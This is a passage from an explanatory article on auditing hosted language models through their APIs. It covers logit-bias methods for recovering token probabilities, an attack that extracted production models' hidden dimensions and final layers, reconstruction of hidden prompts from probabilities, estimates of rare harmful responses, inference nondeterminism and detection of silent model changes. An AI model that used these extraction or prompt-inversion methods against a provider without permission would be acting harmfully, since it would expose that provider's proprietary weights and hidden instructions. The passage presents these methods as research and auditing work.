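$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=\frac{q}{q+e^{b}(1-q)}$$

In the earlier three-token example, "Melbourne" had a probability of 0.016. A bias of 5 raises it to 0.705, and the formula recovers the original 0.016 from that value. The same method works for a low-ranked token in a real vocabulary. A large enough bias moves the token into the short list of logprobs that the API returns, and the evaluator then uses the formula to recover its original probability.

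With a very large bias, however, q is so close to 1 that rounding destroys 1 − q. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, avoid this by leaving the top token unbiased as a reference:

$$\log p_i=\log q_i-b-\log q_{\text{top}}+\log p_{\text{top}}$$

An API that returns five logprobs then gives the logprobs of four new tokens per call, so a 100,000-token vocabulary takes 25,000 calls. However, OpenAI's API could return slightly different logprobs for identical requests. Finlayson and colleagues treated these as coming from several copies of the model. They left a second token unbiased and used its gap from the top token to identify which copy had produced the response. With four copies, recovering the full vocabulary takes about 133,000 calls.

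A user can recover probabilities from an API that returns no logprobs, provided it accepts a logit bias. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) set the temperature to 0, so that the API always returns the top token, and find the smallest bias that makes it return a chosen token instead. That bias equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. They double the bias until the API returns the chosen token, then use binary search to narrow down the value. The number of queries is the vocabulary size times the bits of precision, or about 512,000 for a 32,000-token vocabulary at 16 bits. In a simulation on Llama 2 7B, this recovered useful probabilities in fewer queries than random sampling, which almost never produces the unlikely tokens.

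Finlayson and colleagues estimate that such a search takes 800,000 calls for a 100,000-token vocabulary, but they use a base-10 logarithm where halving requires base 2. Repeatedly halving an interval from a width of 100 to a width of one millionth takes about 27 steps per token, or 2.7 million calls in total.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found faster searches that adjust many tokens at once. They also showed that an API returning just the top token's logprob, and allowing only a bias of 0 or −1, still leaks. Lowering token t by 1 makes the top token slightly more probable. If the top token's logprob moves from y to y′, then

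$$p_t=\frac{1-e^{\,y-y'}}{1-e^{-1}}$$

For a one-in-a-million token the shift is tiny, so precision suffers. The table scales their measured costs to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| What the API returns | Method | Queries for one full distribution | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Bias four tokens, keep a reference | 25,000 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob only | Lower one token by 1 | 100,000 | 6.1 |
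| Text only | Search one token at a time | 1,000,000 | 7.2 |
| Text only | Best search over many tokens at once | 370,000 | 18.0 |

These methods recover the distribution at one position after one prompt. Scoring a supplied sentence requires only one token's probability at each position, which takes far fewer queries than recovering the full distributions, but the evaluator still has to get the model to continue from each prefix.

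### What full distributions reveal about a model

Most language models compute their logits in a last step that multiplies a list of d numbers, the hidden state h, by a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token:

$$z=Wh,\qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{v\times d}$$

The hidden dimension d is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary size v can be 100,000. For every prompt, the logits are a weighted sum of the same d columns of W, so they lie in the same d-dimensional subspace of the v-dimensional space. If d were 1 and v were 3, every possible set of logits would fall on one line.

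An outsider can measure a model's hidden dimension, d, by collecting logit vectors for more than d prompts, stacking them into a matrix and finding its rank, the number of linearly independent rows. Rounding errors obscure the exact rank, so in practice they compute the singular values and count those before a sharp drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, and the count of large singular values stopped growing at 2,048. The method came within one of the correct dimension on five of six open models. On the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model uses only 757 dimensions.

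The same calculation recovers W up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix G. No number of queries can determine G, because a model with weights WG and hidden states G⁻¹h produces identical logits.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its production models in early 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting the last layer |
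|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The extracted layers for ada and babbage closely matched the real ones after the researchers corrected for G. The attack recovers only one of a model's many layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the rest.

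Finlayson and colleagues independently collected nearly 6,000 distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between indices 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the model's hidden dimension was 4,096, because dimensions are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. From this they suggested a size of around 7 billion active parameters. Both inferences are shaky. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and models of the same width can differ a lot in depth, and therefore in parameter count.

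For auditors, the subspace may be more useful than the dimension. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not that of any other checkpoint, including the ones just before and after. If a hosted model's logits change but its subspace does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes too, the last layer has changed. Knowing the subspace also reduces the number of API calls needed for later measurements. Once an auditor has d full distributions, about d token probabilities determine each further one, so a measurement that took 25,000 calls now takes around 1,000.

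### The restrictions that followed

Finlayson and colleagues hoped providers would treat the leak as a feature that lets customers check what they are buying, while Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability. Carlini's group warned the affected companies before publishing and listed defences such as adding noise, limiting the number of biased queries per prompt, and refusing requests that combine logit bias with logprobs. Refusing those requests makes the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

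The changes did not immediately stop the slower searches. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering logit bias, greedy decoding and the logprob of the most likely token. It recovers other tokens' logprobs by bisection because the API no longer shows how a bias changes the logprobs.

For the same reason, removing logprobs alone is a weak defence, but removing logit bias is a strong one. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full distributions without logit bias. Next-token probabilities can also reveal hidden prompts, as well as model dimensions. Morris and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from these probabilities, and it recovered 27% of test prompts for Llama 2 7B word for word. Much of the information was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. In a smaller experiment,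 the top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, yet using only those tokens cut the reconstruction score by 45%.

Temperature control would be a partial substitute. At temperature T, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities becomes the original ratio to the power 1/T. A token 10,000 times less likely than the top one at T = 1 is only 100 times less likely at T = 2, so an evaluator can estimate the ratio at T = 2 by counting samples, then square it to recover the original. Squaring roughly doubles the relative error, but this still takes far fewer samples than counting at T = 1. It works only where the API applies the temperature setting, which rules out OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's leading models.

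On an endpoint with no logprobs, logit bias or temperature control, an evaluator can estimate probabilities only by sampling repeatedly and counting the answers. This measures how often a model gives a particular answer, down to probabilities of perhaps one in a thousand on an ordinary budget, at whatever temperature and truncation the provider has chosen. If the provider cuts off unlikely tokens, some outputs to which the model assigns nonzero probability will never appear. The evaluator cannot recover logits, hidden dimensions or the probabilities of supplied sentences.

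With reasoning models, counting does have one advantage over logprobs, because it averages over the different reasoning in each run.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Ordinary counting is least useful for rare outputs, which worry safety researchers most because a behaviour that appears once in a million responses will appear daily in a widely used product. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a small sample can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. Anyone with black-box access could repeat that experiment, but it takes more than three million responses per model.

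Angell and colleagues cut the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample k responses x_i from it, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A response that the unsafe version produces a hundred times as often as the original model gets a weight of one hundredth. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Even if an outsider used another model as the unsafe one, they would still need the hosted model's probability for a supplied text as the numerator, and the API does not return it.

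Most other methods need at least as much access. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random prompts would make a chosen token the model's top choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Their methods beat plain sampling, but they used gradients, logits or activations, and the models had only one, two or four layers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that searches over prompts often find no examples and return an estimate of zero, so they search the space of activations instead. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) allocates more of its budget to partial responses that look promising based on the model's internal representations. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of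 Large Language Models*, describe the field as still in its infancy.

Forecasting needs less access. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly researchers at Anthropic, measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour and extrapolate from the ten highest values. They convert p to a score and fit a straight line, with constants a and b, against the logarithm of the number of prompts n:

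$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),\qquad \log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi+b$$

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, and the line implies that it shrinks to three quarters of its size with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is then 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

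In tests on Claude models with up to 90,000 prompts about dangerous substances, forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use, which an outsider can rarely check. Jones and colleagues calculated most of their probabilities from the logprobs of a fixed harmful text. Without logprobs, an evaluator can estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling, but taking 1,000 samples for each of 1,000 prompts requires a million requests.

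Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method that needs only prompts and responses. They call it RareTrap, and it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 random points and convert each into a 40-token prompt, using a fixed map built from a small open-weight model.
2. Send the prompts and score each response for severity, for example by its length.
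3. Keep the 100 most severe cases and make small random changes to their points, accepting only changes that stay above the new cut-off. This takes 900 more queries.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target severity.

Each round narrows the search to a tenth of the remaining probability. After m levels, with a share s of the last set reaching the target, the estimate is

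$$\hat p=0.1^{\,m-1}\,s$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The cut-offs rose from 878 to 1,719 to 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the fourth set reached the target. After 3,700 queries, the estimated probability was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. Plain sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such response. For GPT-5.4 at its xhigh reasoning setting, the probability of reaching the same length was 1.3%, measured with 1,900 queries. In nearly all of those cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole token budget and the API returned no visible text.

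These figures are not estimates of how often customers will see runaway responses, because the prompts are random token sequences. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some open-weight models' results by up to two orders of magnitude. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet, so that result partly reflects the filter. The formula also assumes that a prompt always gets the same response. This was true of the open-weight models but not of the two hosted ones, which Eshra and colleagues ran at the providers' default sampling settings. They checked the method against plain sampling on only four open-weight configurations.

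RareTrap also needs a behaviour that varies by degree. The search can reach a 20,000-token response by way of a 2,000-token one, but it has no intermediate steps to follow if a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one secret phrase.

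## Why the same query gives different answers

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt, mostly because the serving software deliberately samples each token. Chauvin and colleagues distinguish this from unintentional nondeterminism, in which the probabilities change between identical requests. When they sent GPT-4.1 the one-letter prompt "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the logprob of each token fluctuated around an average.

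Setting the temperature to zero removes only the deliberate randomness of sampling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that many regression tests, and many pipelines in which one model grades another's answers, rely on a model at temperature zero always giving the same output. This assumption can fail even when someone runs an open-weight model on their own server.

### How other users' traffic changes the arithmetic

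Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, so sums may be rounded and the total can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in many different orders and got 102 different totals.

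The operations a model uses to generate text generally add numbers in a fixed order for a given input size, but the input size changes, which can change the order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a common alternative explanation, that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of addition. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab dispute this. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

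A server processes many users' requests in a batch. In a large batch, each core can do all the additions for one request. In a small batch, assigning one core to each request would leave other cores idle, so the software may split one request's sum among several cores and combine the partial sums. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server would produce the same outputs if it received the same set of requests again, but a customer can't see or control the other requests.

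A tiny change in the logits usually has no visible effect, but it can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so the top token changed from "know" to "have". Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer can change too.

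Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. The completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

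The researchers then replaced the relevant low-level programs, or kernels, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, an ordinary kernel might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, or into a different number if more cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel always splits it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

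The fix makes the server slower. In a speed test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version 55 seconds and an improved one 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the default. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, another serving program, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text at full speed, then checking it and rolling back tokens that fail the check. With this method, the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs deterministic answers.

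### Hardware, routing and expert selection

Batch-invariant kernels give identical results only when the hardware type and software version stay the same. A large provider may use several types of GPU, and Chauvin and colleagues note that it is likely to send successive requests to different ones.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of hardware on four open-weight models. They tested 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. They always chose the most likely token. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit number formats, and FP32 is a 32-bit format. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits than FP16.

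| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The largest figure equals nearly three problems out of 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, no model's standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points, because changes to individual answers average out over more questions. The reasoning models varied more because they write thousands of tokens and their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero, but customers of a hosted model cannot choose the number format.

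Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation. A small router sends each token to a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) explains that if each expert has limited capacity, the experts available to one user's token can depend on the other sequences in the batch. A change of experts can have a larger effect than rounding, because different weights process the token. Outsiders can't tell which hosted models work this way.

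*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents kernels that give bit-identical results on different types of GPU. If a provider used them, they would remove the variation caused by both hardware and batching.

### Seeds and fingerprints

A seed fixes the random numbers that the software uses for sampling. Suppose "Canberra" has a probability of 0.867 and the software picks it whenever the random number is below that. With a fixed seed, the number might be 0.8671 every time, which gives "Sydney". If a different batch size raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.8672, the same seed gives "Canberra". *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the sampling but not the numerical differences that come from serving.

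OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in November 2023 and promised "mostly" deterministic outputs. Developers had to use the same seed in every request and check that the response's system_fingerprint field, which identified the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings, had not changed. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

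OpenAI's reference for its Chat Completions endpoint still lists both features but now marks them as deprecated, which usually means the company may withdraw them. The sample response on that page, from GPT-6 Astra, contains no fingerprint. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API for new projects, and a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that this API has no seed setting. Another user suggests setting top_p to one millionth so that only the top token can appear. This would not prevent batch effects, and OpenAI's leading models do not support top_p.

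The AI company Cohere still offers a seed and says that repeating a request with the same seed will return the same tokens. It adds that model updates may invalidate the seed, so it does not guarantee long-term reproducibility.

### Error bars on an accuracy score

Since evaluators can't remove this randomness from a hosted model, they have to measure it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If each of n answers is right or wrong, the earlier formula for the standard error of an estimated probability applies, where p is now the average score s̄. The 95% confidence interval is

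$$\bar s\pm1.96\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)/n}$$

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.79 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 76.5% to 83.5%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages, and a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. Miller's correction adds up the deviations within each related group, or cluster, c before squaring:

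$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Bigr)^2}$$

With Anthropic models, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, a set of school math problems in several languages. Such underestimates may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, an interval reported as plus or minus 3.5 points should be plus or minus 7.

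### What repeated runs can and cannot reduce

A score's variance has two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, and the other from the model answering the same question differently each time. If the evaluator asks each question K times and averages the answers, the variance of the overall score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

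Here x is the model's true success rate on a question, which varies between questions, and σ_i² is the variance of its answers to question i. Only the second part shrinks with K. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the first part 1/12 and the second 1/6. For a 500-question benchmark, this gives:

| Answers per question | Variance compared with one answer | 95% interval |
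|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | ±4.4 points |
| 2 | 67% | ±3.6 |
| 4 | 50% | ±3.1 |
| 6 | 44% | ±2.9 |
| No limit | 33% | ±2.5 |

With token probabilities, an evaluator could reach the last row immediately on multiple-choice questions that need no reasoning, by scoring the probability of the right answer instead of one sampled answer. Without them, every improvement takes more requests. Repeated answers do not count as extra questions, so treating ten answers to each of 500 questions as 5,000 independent results would wrongly shrink the interval around 80% to plus or minus 1.1 points.

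Some evaluators care only about a fixed set of questions, for example when they check whether an endpoint still answers them as it did last month. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that in this case only the variation in the answers matters, so evaluators can make the error as small as their budget allows by repeating the questions.

Some endpoints still let users lower the temperature, but Miller advises against doing so to reduce noise. In the example above, temperature zero would turn a 60% success rate into 100% and a 40% rate into 0%. The answers to each question would stop varying, but the variance between questions would triple from 1/12 to 1/4. In a second example, lowering the temperature also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

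### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B 84% on the same 500 questions. Treating the scores as independent gives the 4-point difference an interval of plus or minus 4.8 points, which includes zero. But models tend to find the same questions hard, and an evaluator who has the results for each question can use this:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}$$

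With a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to plus or minus 3.4 points, and B's lead is statistically significant. Narrowing the interval this way takes no extra requests, but it requires question-level results, which developers often leave out when they publish scores.

Miller also gives a formula for the smallest true difference, δ, that a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate:

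$$\delta=2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

Here ω² is the variance of the difference between the two models' true success rates, and the other terms are each model's answer variance divided by its number of answers per question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers δ from 13.2 to 7.5 points. A small benchmark therefore cannot distinguish models a few points apart, even with many answers per question.

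Leaderboards compare more than two models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models and tests it on six. Six models make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 0.75 false differences on average. The evaluator has to correct for this before claiming a ranking.

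### Why agents vary more

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. One different token can change which command it runs, what it reads next and whether it succeeds.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models with two sets of agent software on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They used two temperature settings, one of them zero, and repeated every combination ten times, for 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. At temperature zero, runs first differed later (for one model, at a median of token 56 instead of token 5), but the scores were no steadier.

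In one case, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be even noisier, although they did not test this directly.

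They recommend reporting two further figures next to the average success rate. Both start from a task that the agent solves in c of m runs:

$$p_{\text{any}}=1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},\qquad p_{\text{all}}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all k do, with both averaged over all the tasks. One agent had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. For a dangerous capability, pass@5 may be the more relevant figure, because an attacker can try again.

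At the median level of noise, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts account only for noise on the same 500 tasks, not for uncertainty about other tasks. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more than the average score. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

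The evaluator's computers add to the variation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones, partly because strict limits killed some tasks midway. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

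### What an API user can do

Evaluators can ask each question several times, average the scores for each question, and report a confidence interval along with the number of questions and repeats. To compare two hosted models, they should alternate requests between them so that any change in traffic is likely to affect both. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it has not formally measured the effect, and suggests running coding evaluations at different times on different days. A provider can avoid this problem by reserving hardware for its own tests, which outsiders can't easily do.

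A thousand requests sent within ten minutes may all run under similar traffic, so they are weak evidence of how the endpoint behaves at other times. Spreading them over a week gives a better average and a confidence interval that more accurately reflects the uncertainty.

Repeating a query averages out the noise but does not reveal its cause. Suppose an endpoint scores 80% every morning and 77% every evening, with enough repeats to rule out chance. The drop could come from larger batches, slow responses that run into a time limit, a different type of GPU, or a cheaper model that the provider uses at busy hours. More repeats would give a more precise estimate of the 3-point gap but would not show which of these caused it.

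## Detecting that a hosted model has changed

A provider can change the weights, serving software or hidden instructions behind an endpoint without changing the endpoint's name. Since 2025, providers have confirmed several such unannounced changes, usually after users complained.

### Confirmed changes and complaints

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems lowered the quality of Claude's answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output from Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. For almost two weeks, a compiler bug interfered with how Claude Haiku 3.5 selected the most probable tokens.

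Anthropic had the weights, logits and server logs for Claude, yet its tests missed bugs for weeks in 2025. Its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 problems from 5 August to 4 September, but Anthropic opened the incident only in early September. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that internal checks missed the bugs at first and that Anthropic found them after many reports from users. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

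The Grok incidents of 2025 involved system prompts. On 14 May someone changed the prompt of X's Grok chatbot, which began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", as it had after an incident in February. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process, and that the company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub from then on.

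Anthropic confirmed further changes in 2026, all in Claude Code, its programming agent. On the forum Hacker News, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote that a fault in the software around the model had appeared on 26 January and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January. Then Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes:

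- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April. A message in the product had explained the change, so it was not silent.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
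- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic's API was not affected, so someone monitoring the API endpoint would have seen none of this. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which tested how far models validate pseudo-science, found the same gap between product and endpoint. In October 2025, the scores Grok 4 gave through its web interface ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75. The mean through the API was 24.8 both times. Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation, so the update is a probable but unconfirmed cause of the shift.

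User complaints alone are weaker evidence that a model has changed. When one user published a detailed analysis of Claude Code's reasoning, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied that one of the settings in question hid the reasoning from the screen without changing how the model reasoned. Outsiders can't easily check that reply, but the complaint doesn't establish that the model changed either.

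### What rerunning a benchmark can show

The obvious test is to ask the same questions again and compare the scores. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model had become much worse.

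Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The model's behaviour had changed, but this was not evidence that it had become less capable. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and measured accuracy of 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

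The prime-number test detected a real change that would have mattered to developers whose software relied on the old behaviour. But a lower score can come from a different default guess, a new answer format or a lost ability, and evaluators can tell which only by examining the individual answers. Chauvin and colleagues note in their paper on logprob tracking that the two ChatGPT versions were openly different, so the prime-number test measured the effect of an announced update.

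Benchmark reruns need many answers to detect a small change. For a fixed set of n questions with K answers each, before and after, Miller's formula from the previous section reduces to

$$\delta=2.8\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{nK}}$$

Here δ is the smallest drop that the comparison detects 80% of the time. In the Hacker News thread about the January fault, a co-author of the programming benchmark SWE-bench criticised a public tracker of Claude Code that seemed to run 50 tasks once a day, and suggested 300 tasks run five or ten times. With the answer variance from Miller's example (1/6), the formula gives these figures for comparing one day with another:

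| Daily test | Answers per day | Smallest drop detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once | 50 | 23 points |
| 300 tasks, five times | 1,500 | 4.2 points |
| 300 tasks, ten times | 3,000 | 3.0 points |

The April instruction on shorter responses lowered the score on one of Anthropic's evaluations by 3%, after weeks of testing on a narrower set of evaluations had found no regression. A fault that affects only some requests is even harder to detect. If 16% of requests go to a faulty server and accuracy on those requests falls by 10 points, average accuracy falls by 1.6 points. Detecting that drop would take about 10,000 answers from before the change and 10,000 from after.

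DailyBench, a project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day to detect changes, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tracking the logprobs of one token

Changing a model's weights usually changes its probabilities for almost any prompt, so a monitor does not need hard questions. Logprob tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output with its logprobs. Those logprobs fluctuate between identical requests because of the batch and hardware effects described earlier, so the method compares averages. It works like this:

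1. Send the prompt N times in each of two periods. Each response lists the k most probable tokens and their logprobs.
2. Collect every token that appears in any response. If a token is missing from one response, give it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's logprobs within each period, which gives ā_i⁽¹⁾ and ā_i⁽²⁾ for token i.
4. Average the absolute differences over all n_tok tokens:

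$$S=\frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

For example, suppose that one token's average moves from −0.51 to −0.61 and another's from −1.19 to −1.05. The differences are 0.10 and 0.14, so S is 0.12. Whether that is large depends on how much the logprobs normally fluctuate. A permutation test answers this by pooling all 2N responses, splitting them at random into two groups of N, and calculating S again. After B random splits, the p-value is the share that gave a value at least as large as the real one:

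$$\hat p=\frac{\text{number of random splits whose statistic is at least } S}{B}$$

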